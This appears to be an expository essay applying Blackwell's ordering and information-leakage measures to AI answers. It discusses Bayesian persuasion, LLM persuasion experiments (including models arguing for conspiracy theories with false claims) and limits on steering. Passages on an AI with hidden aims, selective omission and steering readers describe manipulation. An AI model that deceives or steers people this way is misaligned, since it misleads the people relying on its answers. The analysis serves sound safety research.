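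The 80% AI has a deficiency of 0.1 relative to the 90% AI, because the clerk does best by leaving its answers unchanged. To imitate the no-false-alarms channel with the never-misses one, he should keep a third of the "faulty" answers and change the rest to "sound". Faulty parts are then called "faulty" with probability 1/3 instead of 1/2, and sound parts with probability 1/6 instead of 0. The deficiency is therefore 1/6, and by symmetry it is the same in the other direction.

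The deficiency also measures how narrowly one AI fails to dominate another. In Blackwell's ordering, the decisive AI does not dominate an almost useless one that recommends replacement with probabilities 0.49, 0.50 and 0.52. But a clerk can turn the decisive AI's answers into recommendations with probabilities 0.4875, 0.5025 and 0.5175, so its deficiency is only 0.0025. In the opposite direction, the deficiency is about 0.485. A developer who saw both numbers could easily choose the decisive AI.

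Like Blackwell's ordering, the deficiency involves no prior, and one can calculate it with a linear program for any number of states.

### The informativeness gap

Feng and colleagues propose a measure for comparing predictors, which are channels that output the probability of a yes/no outcome. The informativeness gap of predictor P over predictor Q is the largest payoff advantage of P over Q across all decision problems in which each action's payoff differs by at most 1 between the two outcomes.

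If both predictors are perfectly calibrated, the gap is

$$\mathrm{Gap}(P,Q)=2\,\max_t\,\bigl[F_P(t)-F_Q(t)\bigr],$$

where F(t) is the quantity from the integrated-distribution test: the expected gain over scrapping everything for an inspector with threshold t.

The formula follows from the shape of payoffs. A recipient's best expected payoff is a convex function of her posterior x, and on this scale its slope always lies between −1 and 1. In the decision problem with the largest advantage, this function is a V, with slope −1 up to x = t and slope 1 after that. It equals 2·max(t − x, 0) + (x − t). Both predictors have the same average posterior, so the x − t term cancels when we compare their expected payoffs, and the difference is 2[F_P(t) − F_Q(t)].

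At even odds, F is 0.05 higher for the 90% AI than for the 80% AI at every threshold between 0.2 and 0.8, so the gap is 0.1. The gap in the other direction is zero. F(1/3) is 1/12 for the never-misses channel and 0 for the no-false-alarms channel, so the gap is 1/6. At a threshold of 2/3, the no-false-alarms channel has the same advantage.

| Channel A | Channel B | Gap of A over B | Gap of B over A |
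|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 0.1 | 0 |
| Never misses | No false alarms | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 99.9% | Never misses | 0.33 | 0.0005 |

One can also find the gap by matching beliefs. Each posterior from P is divided among the posteriors from Q, using all of Q's posteriors in their correct proportions. If some division makes every posterior from P equal the average of the Q posteriors matched to it, P has no advantage. Otherwise, Feng and colleagues prove, the gap is the smallest average mismatch any division can achieve. The 90% AI's posterior of 0.9 can be matched to an average of at most 0.8, so the mismatch is 0.1.

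The best reply to the objection about arbitrary payoffs is in the last row of the table. These two AIs have no Blackwell ranking because of the inspector who could lose 2,000 on a single part, but nobody whose payoffs are on a fixed scale can prefer the AI that never misses by more than 0.0005.

But fixing the scale doesn't make her stakes any smaller. If payoffs can differ by 2,000 instead of 1, the largest possible advantage is 2,000 times as large, or 1 instead of 0.0005. A developer who ignores small gaps is therefore ranking AIs for all recipients whose stakes are below some limit. That is reasonable for factory parts but harder to defend for an AI that answers questions about poisons, because some readers may have enormous stakes.

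Unlike the deficiency, the gap also depends on how common the outcome is. If only 1% of parts are faulty, the gap of the 90% AI over the 80% AI falls from 0.1 to about 0.01.

### Readers who take forecasts at face value

The main advantage of the gap over earlier measures is that it also applies to predictors that are not calibrated. Feng and colleagues assume that users take every forecast at face value. If κ(x) is the true frequency of the outcome when the forecast is x, their formula amounts to replacing F(t) with

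$$A(t)=\sum_{x\le t}p(x)\,\bigl(t-\kappa(x)\bigr).$$

The inspector still ships a part whenever the stated probability of a fault is at most t, but her gain depends on the true frequency.

Estimating the gap requires only a record of forecasts and outcomes. A(t) is the average of t minus the outcome (1 or 0), counting only forecasts of at most t, so it doesn't require a separate estimate of κ for each forecast. The number of records needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many. This makes the gap more practical to estimate than exact Blackwell dominance is to test, since small sampling errors can overturn the result of an exact test.

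A drawback of this approach is that a tiny change in the forecasts can change the gap a lot. Suppose it rains on half of all days. One forecaster always announces a 50% chance of rain, and another announces 49% on every rainy day and 51% on every dry day. Their forecasts are almost identical, but someone who believes them and bets on the more likely outcome is right half the time with the constant forecaster and never right with the other. The constant forecaster's advantage is at least 0.5, even if the other forecaster's numbers move much closer to 50%.

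Feng and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove a trilemma. A measure of how much more informative one predictor is than another can't have all three of these properties:

- It is small whenever the largest payoff advantage is small.
- It is large whenever the largest payoff advantage is large.
- It changes only slightly when the forecasts change slightly.

The informativeness gap lacks the third property because of miscalibration. Between calibrated predictors, moving the forecasts by an average of 0.01 changes the gap by at most 0.01. A Bayesian who knew the second forecaster's table could reverse its forecasts, so she would find it perfect.

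### Four language models compared

Feng and colleagues measured the gap for four language models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen-Plus. The models gave probabilities for ten kinds of event involving rain or the price of Bitcoin. Each kind of event had six pairs of models to compare, for a total of 60 comparisons.

The researchers call two predictors comparable at tolerance s if at least one has a gap of no more than s over the other. They call the pair strictly comparable if one gap is no more than s and the other is above s, which gives a clear reason to prefer one predictor.

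At a tolerance of zero, few pairs were comparable, as expected for models with similar accuracy. At 0.05, more than 80% were comparable, and at 0.1 essentially all were. Nearly 60% were strictly comparable at 0.1. In the rest, neither model could outperform the other by more than 0.1, so the choice between them didn't matter at that tolerance.

This is encouraging for a developer who doesn't know the recipients, but 0.1 is not a small tolerance. At even odds, it is the entire gap between a 90% AI and an 80% AI, and a quarter of the 0.4 gap between the 90% AI and no AI. The result at 0.05 is therefore more informative.

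The gap can also help when standard scores disagree, for example about a forecast of whether it would rain on a single day. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, and the calibration error is the average difference between the forecast and the true frequency. Lower is better for both.

| | Gemini | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.232 | 0.252 |
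| Calibration error | 0.365 | 0.358 |
| Gap over the other model | 0.215 | 0.082 |

Gemini had the better Brier score and Qwen the better calibration. The gap favours Gemini, whose greatest advantage was for users who act when the probability of rain is above 0.65. Gemini's forecasts were on the same side of that threshold as the true frequency of rain 82% of the time, compared with 60% for Qwen's. Qwen was better for users with low thresholds, with its greatest advantage at 0.23. A developer who chose Gemini would be making a sensible guess about the users, but those with low thresholds could lose as much as 0.082. At a tolerance of 0.05, this pair isn't comparable.

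In another case, GPT-4o mini and Gemini forecast whether the price of Bitcoin would rise by $100. Their Brier scores were almost equal, at 0.283 and 0.284, as were their calibration errors, at 0.164 and 0.168. The gap again favoured Gemini, by 0.118 to 0.042.

These were poor forecasts. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than Qwen's score for rain and both scores for Bitcoin. The calibration errors are so large that much of the gap may come from miscalibration, not a lack of information. A reader who knew how each model erred could correct for it and might rank the models differently. The models are also mostly small and dated, and all the outcomes were yes or no, so the share of comparable pairs could be quite different for current models or for questions with more possible answers.

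The researchers then tested whether recalibrating the models would help users. They applied six standard methods and measured the gap of the original forecasts over the recalibrated ones, which is the most that any user could lose from the change. In nearly half of all cases, some user could lose more than 0.05 from temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by a common factor. The same was true in about 30% of cases for histogram binning, which groups similar forecasts and replaces each group with a single number. Adding a penalty for this loss to the training objective reduced it, most clearly for temperature scaling.

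A Bayesian who knows the scaling factor can undo temperature scaling, so it harms only readers who believe the stated probabilities.

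## Does a more informative channel give an AI more influence?

All the orderings so far rank channels by how well they serve the recipient. A developer may worry more about what an AI can get its readers to do. The same ordering would work for this if an AI that tells people less also has less power over them, but whether it does depends on what influence means.

An AI's influence could mean the value of its answers, which is how much they improve the recipient's expected payoff. It could mean their range, which is the set of ways the answers let her actions depend on a state she can't see. Or it could mean steering, which is how often she takes the action the AI prefers. Steering is closest to the ordinary idea of persuasion, which Little (2023) defines as an attempt to change someone's beliefs or behaviour in the sender's favour.

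### What noise always reduces

Garbling can't increase the value of a channel to a Bayesian recipient. This is the easy direction of Blackwell's theorem.

Garbling can't widen the range either, because someone with the original channel can add the noise herself and respond as a reader of the garbled channel would.

This argument doesn't use a prior, a payoff or Bayes' rule, so it holds even if the recipient is credulous or contrary, or decides by coin toss. With the 90% AI, an inspector can be at most 80 percentage points more likely to scrap a faulty part than a sound one, however she reads the answers. With the 80% AI the maximum is 60 points, and with a useless channel it is zero. The argument assumes that she has no other information about the part and no key for decoding the answers.

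Range also limits what an answerer can do with a completely obedient reader. Suppose a saboteur can tell an inspector how to respond to each answer. The saboteur is then making the decisions, so Blackwell's theorem applies to his payoffs instead of hers. If he wants faulty parts shipped and sound ones scrapped, he gets that result for 90% of parts through the 90% channel and 80% through the 80% channel.

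But a saboteur who wants every part shipped needs no information, because "ship everything" doesn't depend on the state and is therefore possible with every channel, even a useless one. Range therefore can't limit steering when the answerer wants the same action in every state.

### A prosecutor and a judge

Even a fully rational recipient can be easier to steer with a less informative channel. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives an example in which 30% of defendants are guilty. A judge gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the example assumes that she convicts. A prosecutor gets 1 for every conviction, whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses the channel by choosing how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order, and he must report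 the result honestly.

Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts the 30% who are guilty.

The prosecutor can do better. The judge convicts only when guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so at least half of the people she convicts must be guilty. Since only 30% of defendants are guilty, she can convict at most 60%. To reach that figure, the prosecutor needs a report of "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for an equal number of innocent ones. Innocent people make up 70% of defendants, so the report must call 3/7 of them guilty:

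| | Report "guilty" | Report "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant is guilty | 1 | 0 |
| Defendant is innocent | 3/7 | 4/7 |

After a "guilty" result, the probability of guilt is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5, which is just enough to convict. The judge convicts 60% of defendants although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

This channel is a garbling of full information, because a clerk could produce it from the true findings by changing "innocent" to "guilty" three times in seven.

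| Channel | Value to the judge | Largest possible gap between the conviction rates of guilty and innocent people | Share of defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Prosecutor's choice | 0 | 4/7 | 60% |
| Full information | 0.3 | 1 | 30% |

The prosecutor's channel has no value to the judge. She is right 70% of the time with it, the same as if she acquitted everyone. The channel changes her mistakes from acquitting guilty people to convicting innocent ones. Both mistakes reduce her payoff equally, so this change doesn't affect the channel's value to her.

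Adding noise to a channel can increase steering or eliminate it. Suppose the clerk starts by reporting the true findings, then relabels a growing share of innocent defendants as guilty. Each increase makes the channel a garbling of the previous one. As the share rises from zero to 3/7, convictions rise from 30% to 60%, and correct verdicts fall by the same amount. Beyond 3/7, a report of "guilty" no longer convinces the judge, and convictions drop to zero.

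The convex-order form of Blackwell's theorem implies that a more informative channel is always at least as good for the answerer when the answerer's expected payoff is a convex function of the recipient's posterior. An AI that wants exactly what the recipient wants meets this condition, because its payoff is the same as hers. The prosecutor's payoff jumps from 0 to 1 at a posterior of 0.5, so it is neither convex nor concave. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that an answerer with a concave payoff does best by revealing nothing.

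### Why the judge's average belief can't be moved

With the prosecutor's channel, the judge's posterior is 0 for 40% of defendants and 0.5 for the other 60%. The average is 0.3, which is her prior. Tamuz (2026), in *The Value and Cost of Information*, calls this the martingale property of beliefs, and it holds for every channel. Multiplying the probability of an answer by the posterior after it gives the probability that the defendant is guilty and the judge receives that answer. Adding these up over all answers gives the total probability of guilt, which is the prior.

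Informally, if the judge expected the report to make her more confident of guilt on average, she would already have a reason to be more confident.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only constraint on the prosecutor. By choosing the right channel, he can produce any set of posterior beliefs that averages to the prior. Her verdict changes only at 0.5, so he puts as many defendants as he can exactly there. He puts the rest at 0, which keeps the average at the prior and loses him no convictions, because she would have acquitted those people anyway.

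The prosecutor's gain depends on this sudden change. Suppose the report went to a large group of judges with the same prior, whose thresholds for conviction were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share who would convict a defendant would then equal the posterior probability of guilt, and would average 30% whichever channel the prosecutor chose.

The average is also fixed only from the judge's own point of view. If she thinks that 30% of defendants are guilty when 60% really are, a full investigation will raise her average belief to 60%. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* studies this kind of case, where one person predicts the beliefs of another who has a different prior. A shift in people's average belief therefore does not prove that someone manipulated them, since they may have learned something true.

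### What the prosecutor has to know and promise

The example assumes that the prosecutor commits to the channel. If he could rewrite the report after seeing it, he would write "guilty" every time. The judge would expect this, learn nothing from the report and acquit everyone.

Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that it is reasonable to assume the sender can commit where law or procedure binds the sender. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals accept a clinical trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling patients. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender who can't commit never gains more from a rational receiver than a sender who can.

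An AI developer makes roughly this kind of commitment by fixing a model before anyone uses it. But readers can discount the model's answers as the judge does only if they know its error rates.

The prosecutor also knows the judge's prior and her threshold. The next table shows what happens with other judges. Its rows list the channels from most to least informative, each a garbling of the one above.

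| Channel | Prior 0.3, convicts at 0.5 | Prior 0.3, convicts at 0.9 | Prior 0.6, convicts at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Calls 1/21 of innocent people guilty | 33% | 33% | 62% |
| Calls 3/7 of innocent people guilty | 60% | 0% | 77% |
| No information | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The channel that works best on the original judge gets no convictions from the stricter one, who needs a 90% probability of guilt. To persuade her, the prosecutor should call only 1 in 21 innocent defendants guilty. The judge in the last column convicts by default, so the prosecutor should tell her nothing. No channel in the table is the most persuasive for all three judges.

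In *Data-Driven Persuasion*, Rosenthal (2025) considers a prosecutor who doesn't know the judge's prior probability of guilt, but does know that the court convicts 40% of defendants and that the judge's threshold for conviction is a 50% probability of guilt. If earlier prosecutors were as persuasive as possible, half of the convicted defendants were guilty and none of the others were, so the prior is 20%. If they were trying to avoid convictions, all of the convicted defendants were guilty and so were half of the others, so the prior is 70%.

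The prosecutor's safest plan is to prepare for the lowest prior by calling every guilty defendant and a quarter of the innocent ones guilty. This guarantees a conviction rate of at least 40%. If the prior is 30%, the rate is 47.5%, but he could have achieved 60% if he had known the prior. Rosenthal shows that even this kind of guarantee fails with two actions and more than two states, where no channel is certain to do as well as the earlier prosecutors did.

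### People can be moved by messages that carry no information

An AI that answers "faulty" about every part is equivalent to silence in Blackwell's ordering. A Bayesian who knows that it always gives this answer will ignore it, but an inspector who believes it is 90% accurate will scrap every part. The AI can therefore influence this inspector without giving any information about the parts, because the inspector is wrong about its accuracy.

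*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to this case. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with an AI that was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. Participants rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. An automated fact-checker with web access rated the AI's claims, and those that scored below 40 out of 100 are counted as false in the table.

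| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Change in belief when it argued for | False claims when it argued for | Change in belief when it argued against | False claims when it argued against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | 26.5% | −12.1 | 11.8% |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | 22.8% | −12.9 | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 818 | +4.6 | 5.9% | −11.0 | 4.0% |

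The AI's side was drawn at random, so it carried no information about whether the theory was true. Its claims did carry some information, because more of them were false when it argued for a theory, and the fact-checker rated 91% of the theories as false. But participants didn't pick up on this. In the first study, they rated the arguments for a theory 4.11 out of 5 for strength on average, and the arguments against 3.84.

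These participants may have reasoned correctly from a mistaken assumption about the channel. Someone who assumes that an AI argues for whichever side the evidence supports could change her mind this much by Bayes' rule. In the first study, the researchers then told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. The study can't separate the effect of the admission from the effect of the rebuttals.

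*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers recruited 76,977 adults in the UK through an online platform. Participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position chosen in advance. The 707 positions were balanced between left and right. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

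On average, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points. A month later, 36–42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Some models were instructed to use a particular technique, such as storytelling or appeals to the participant's moral values. The instruction to provide facts and evidence was the most effective. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the conversation to the participant added only about 0.4 points.

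The researchers also used a model that could search the web to check 466,769 factual claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, accuracy was 62% when it was told to provide information and 78% otherwise.

Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training:

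| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Factual claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

Multiplying these averages gives about five accurate claims and one inaccurate claim in an average conversation, compared with about sixteen accurate and seven inaccurate claims in a maximally persuasive one.

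The false claims may not have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate, but it was no more persuasive. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain points out that the study found a tendency for inaccuracy to increase along with persuasive power. Asking a model for facts doesn't always make it more persuasive either. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which compared four models on two US policy issues, found that this kind of instruction made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT less persuasive.

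In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) report on their experiments about elections in three countries. The chatbots again relied mostly on facts and evidence, and those that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. The US experiment had more than 2,000 participants. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

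These are changes in opinion, whereas steering is about actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured behaviour directly and also found sizeable effects, including on whether people donated a bonus payment and how much effort they put into a clicking task that raised money.

An AI's influence also depends on how people see it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and it was less persuasive when a warning had led them to think it was politically biased. The warning changed readers' beliefs about the channel but didn't change ChatGPT's instructions.

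All of these participants had volunteered for a study, and other people may not spend nine minutes discussing politics with a chatbot. The models tested are also no longer the most capable. The experiments still show that an AI can shift people's views in whichever direction someone chooses, an ability the ordering can't measure.

### Is the ordering a safety criterion?

One could still use Blackwell's ordering to make AI answers safer, by preferring channels that rank lower. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, recommends the ordering as a way to evaluate what an AI knows without reference to its objective. A limit on what an AI can tell people would be similarly attractive because it would apply whatever the readers wanted.

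The best argument for such a limit is that it works against many different aims. Suppose an AI's answers have the same probabilities whether or not a chemical is toxic. A poisoner can't use them to pick out the toxic chemicals, whatever his plans and however he interprets them, unless he has a key to decode them. The same limit applies to an AI with hidden aims. If it wants inspectors to ship only the faulty parts, its answers must depend on which parts are faulty. A developer can also enforce the limit without estimating any tables, by passing the answers through a program that only shortens or rounds them.

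Hackenburg and colleagues' results offer some further support. Across the techniques they compared, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so an AI restricted to short answers might persuade people less. But this is a correlation, and the researchers did not test how removing claims from a given conversation would change its persuasiveness.

The case against is that the ordering measures how much an AI can help, and its ability to steer can increase as the channel becomes less informative. Paxton describes a garbled signal as uniformly worse, which is true for the judge, but the prosecutor gets twice as many convictions from his garbled signal as from full disclosure. A developer who treated less informative channels as safer would choose the prosecutor's channel over full disclosure. Treating more informative channels as safer doesn't work either,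 because full disclosure gets more convictions than silence.

Selective honesty is a practical version of the same problem. An AI that knows ten relevant facts and mentions only the four that favour its side is garbling what it knows, although everything it says is true. David Rand, a senior author on both the UK and the election experiments, told AIhub that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". Such omission may partly explain why Costello and colleagues' AI still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points when it had to be accurate.

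That instruction also reduced steering in a way that conflicts with the proposed criterion. It cut the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory by about two thirds and left the effect of arguing against one roughly unchanged, so the AI's power to persuade depended more on whether its side was true. Adding noise to the answers would have weakened that dependence.

The ordering is therefore a reasonable criterion for limiting what readers can find out, but a poor one for limiting how far an AI can steer them, which depends more on the direction of the noise than on the amount. If the clerk relabelled 3/7 of the guilty defendants as innocent, instead of 3/7 of the innocent defendants as guilty, the largest possible gap between the two conviction rates would still be 4/7, but the judge would convict only 17% of defendants instead of 60%.

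It therefore matters who chooses the noise. Bengio and colleagues propose training a predictor without ever rewarding it for the effects of its answers. The aim is to remove the motive to steer people, not to limit the amount of information. Removing the motive doesn't remove every such effect, though. A cheap forensic test that never missed a guilty person but happened to implicate three in seven innocent people would lead the judge to convict 60% of defendants, even if nobody intended that.

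## Is there a limit on influence that holds for every recipient?

Like developers, people who protect passwords and private data don't know who will receive a system's output, but they want that person to gain as little from it as possible. Quantitative information flow is the branch of computer security that measures how much a system's visible behaviour reveals about a secret to an unknown attacker. It describes systems with the same tables Blackwell used, and for each channel it gives an upper limit on what any recipient can gain.

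Some leaks are unavoidable. A password checker, for example, has to reveal whether a guess was right (Américo, Alvim and McIver, 2018, *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow*). Other leaks are accidental. When someone types over a secure remote connection, the computer sends each keystroke immediately, so an eavesdropper can see the timing of the keystrokes. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) cites a study in which this timing cut the search for a password by a factor of at least 250.

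### The recipient as an attacker

In this field, the state is the secret and the recipient is the attacker. His payoffs are described by a gain function, where g(a,θ) is his gain from action a in state θ. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) introduced gain functions to extend an older model in which the attacker had one try to guess the whole secret. Many attackers are satisfied with less, such as part of a password or a location close to the true one. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) describes an attacker with k tries as one who names a set of k guesses and gains 1 if the secret is among them.

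Leakage is the average change that an answer makes to the attacker's best expected gain. Additive leakage is the gain with the channel minus the gain without it, which we have called the channel's value. Multiplicative leakage is the gain with the channel divided by the gain without it. For any one attacker, both measures rank channels the same way, because his gain without an answer doesn't depend on the channel.

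Security researchers call Q a refinement of P if Q = PG for some garbling table G. Américo and colleagues state the theorem that Q refines P exactly when no attacker, whatever his prior and gain function, expects to gain more from Q than from P. This is the equivalence between the first two of Liang's five forms of Blackwell's theorem, but here a defender prefers the channel that is worth less to the attacker. In computer security, the theorem was only a conjecture until 2014, six decades after Blackwell's papers. Recent work such as *Beyond Epsilon* (Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) uses "Blackwell ordering" as another name for refinement.

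Refinement leaves the same pairs unranked as Blackwell's ordering does. A defender who wants to set a limit therefore needs something else.

### One number for each channel

Suppose that no gain is negative. In the formula for the attacker's best expected gain, replace the probability of each answer, σ(s|θ), with its highest value in any state. This can't lower the total. The highest value no longer depends on θ, so we can move it outside the inner sum:

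$$\sum_s \max_a \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,\sigma(s\mid\theta)\,g(a,\theta)\;\le\;\Bigl(\sum_s \max_\theta \sigma(s\mid\theta)\Bigr)\,\max_a \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,g(a,\theta).$$

The left-hand side is his best expected gain with the channel, and the last factor on the right is his best expected gain without it. The answers therefore multiply his gain by at most

$$M=\sum_s \max_\theta \sigma(s\mid\theta).$$

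To calculate M, you take the highest entry in each column of the channel's table and add them up.

| Channel | Highest chance of "faulty" | Highest chance of "sound" | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Never misses | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| No false alarms | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

M doesn't depend on a prior or a gain function. Because it is a single number, it can rank any two channels. A useless channel has an M of 1.

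For every channel, some attacker reaches the limit, which is partly why *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) calls this measure the most robust estimate of leakage. Suppose there are n equally likely states and the attacker gains 1 by naming the right one. If he names the state in which the answer he received is most probable, the channel raises his probability of being right from 1/n to M/n. For the inspector who only wants to be right, n = 2, so she is right 90% of the time with the 90% channel and 75% with the never-misses channel, as before.

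Garbling never raises M. If a clerk garbles P with G, the highest probability of a garbled answer t in any state is at most the sum, over P's answers s, of G(t|s) times the highest probability of s in any state. For each s, the entries G(t|s) sum to 1 over all t, so adding these bounds over t gives P's M. If one channel Blackwell-dominates another, its M is therefore at least as high.

The converse is false, and the aircraft inspector is a counterexample. Suppose we count 5 for scrapping a faulty part, 1 for shipping a sound one and 0 for a mistake. This scoring leaves the value of every channel unchanged. He expects 2.5 without an AI, 2.7 with the 90% channel and 2.75 with the never-misses channel. The never-misses channel multiplies his gain by more (1.10 instead of 1.08), although its M is lower. M limits how much a recipient could gain, but we can't use it to predict which channel a particular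 recipient will prefer.

The bound also requires that gains are never negative. Suppose a mechanic gains 1 by replacing a faulty part and loses 3 by replacing a sound one. Her expected payoff is 0 without an AI and 1/4 with the no-false-alarms channel, and no finite multiple of 0 equals 1/4. To use the bound, we have to measure her payoffs from her worst possible result, a loss of 3. The value of a channel to her is then at most M − 1 times the amount by which her expected payoff without an AI exceeds that result, which here is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The limit therefore grows with the stakes. M describes one channel on any payoff scale, whereas the informativeness gap compares two channels on a fixed scale.

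Shannon's mutual information can't replace M here. Issa and colleagues repeat Geoffrey Smith's example of two programs, which we can apply to a 64-bit secret number. The first program reveals the whole number if it is divisible by 8, and otherwise outputs 1. The second always reveals the first nine bits. The first program carries slightly less Shannon information, about 8.2 bits compared with 9. But an attacker can guess the whole number correctly at least one time in eight with the first program, and only one time in 2⁵⁵ with the second. M is about 2⁶¹ for the first program and 512 for the second.

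### Limits that need no testing

No probability is above 1, so M is at most the number of possible answers. One yes/no answer can therefore at most double anyone's expected gain. You can know this without testing the AI or even listing the states correctly. M is also at most the number of states, because the highest entry in a column can't exceed the sum of the column.

The limit from counting answers holds even for a reader with a key. The comparison AI, which reports whether a part is in the same condition as a reference part, has an M of 1 if the only states are "faulty" and "sound". An inspector who knows the reference part's condition can use the report to raise her accuracy from 50% to 100%. This doubles her gain, which is the most that two possible answers allow. If a reader's other information is conditionally independent of the answer given the state, the channel's own M still applies,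 because that information only changes her prior and the bound holds for every prior.

The limit M also holds for readers who want to know something that isn't on the list of states, as long as it affects the answer only through the state. The eavesdropper, for example, wants the password and not the timings. Issa and colleagues prove that for any prior that gives every state some chance, some such reader reaches the limit. Suppose a quarter of parts are faulty, and the sound ones come equally from three suppliers. A reader wants to guess whether a part is faulty and, if it isn't, who supplied it. The four possibilities are equally likely, so without an AI she is right 25% of the time. With the 90% AI, she guesses "faulty" when it says the part is faulty, and always guesses the same supplier when it says the part is sound. She is then right 45% of the time, which is 1.8 times as often.

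They show that the limit stays the same even if the attacker can make several guesses, needs only an approximately correct guess, or decides what to guess after reading the answer.

Rounding a numerical answer limits M better than adding noise does. If the quantity can take any value and the reported figure has a bell-shaped random error, M is infinite however large the error is. Seeing the figure can multiply an attacker's chance of guessing the quantity to within one unit by an arbitrarily large factor if his prior is wide enough. Rounding the figure to one of ten levels keeps M at 10 or below.

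### One answer, many answers and long answers

M limits how much an AI's answers help a reader on average, but a particular answer can help her more. Suppose a poison is one of 1,000 equally likely chemicals, and an AI answers only whether it is cyanide. M is 2, so the answer raises her chance of naming the poison from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 on average. But if the answer is "yes", she knows the poison for certain, a thousandfold increase. Issa and colleagues prove that a single answer can multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most the answer's highest probability in any state divided by its overall probability. For "yes", this limit is 1/(1/1,000) = 1,000.

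Garbling also reduces leakage only on average. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) illustrates this with a health database. Someone asks whether the database contains a case of a disease. To protect patients, a program gives the true answer two thirds of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. Suppose the truth is "no" but the program outputs "yes", so a reader with no other information guesses wrong. Now suppose a second program changes half of all "yes" answers to "no", and happens to change this one. The reader now guesses "no" and is right, even though her source is noisier.

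The limit rises quickly with the number of answers. If two answers are independent given the state, M for the pair is at most the product of their separate values. Ten yes/no answers have 1,024 possible combinations, enough to identify one chemical among 1,000, so they can multiply a reader's gain by up to 1,024. This bound holds whether or not she chooses each question after reading the previous answer.

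Kawamoto and colleagues study this problem in Crowds, a protocol that hides who sent a message by passing it through a chain of randomly chosen users. On a mobile network, users move out of range and break the chain, so the sender has to run the protocol again. Each run leaks a little more about who the sender is. The table for many runs becomes too large to analyse directly, so the researchers bound the total leakage using the leakage of each run.

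Making one part of a system less informative can also make the whole more informative. Suppose a provider sends half of all questions to an AI that is always right and half to one that is always wrong, without telling readers which one answered. The combined answers are useless, with an M of 1. If the provider replaces the always-wrong AI with one that answers by coin toss, the combined answers are right 75% of the time and M rises to 1.5, even though the coin-tossing AI is a garbling of the one it replaced. Américo and colleagues prove that total leakage can rise like this when the output doesn't show which component produced it. The average of the components' M is still an upper limit, which is 2 before the replacement and 1.5 after.

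A developer can use the bound for an AI that gives a few verdicts or ratings, but it is useless in practice for long text. Even a model with only 1,000 words to choose from could write 10³⁰ different ten-word answers. The number of states then gives the smaller limit, but that only means the reader might learn the state exactly. Measuring M directly is also impractical for long text. Issa and colleagues show that the number of samples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of possible answers, and also grows as the rarest state becomes rarer.

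### What the bound does to steering

The derivation works for anyone's gain, not just the reader's. Suppose an answerer gains v(a,θ) ≥ 0 when the reader takes action a in state θ. However the reader responds to answers, the answerer's expected gain is at most M times what it would be if the reader always took the single action that is best for the answerer.

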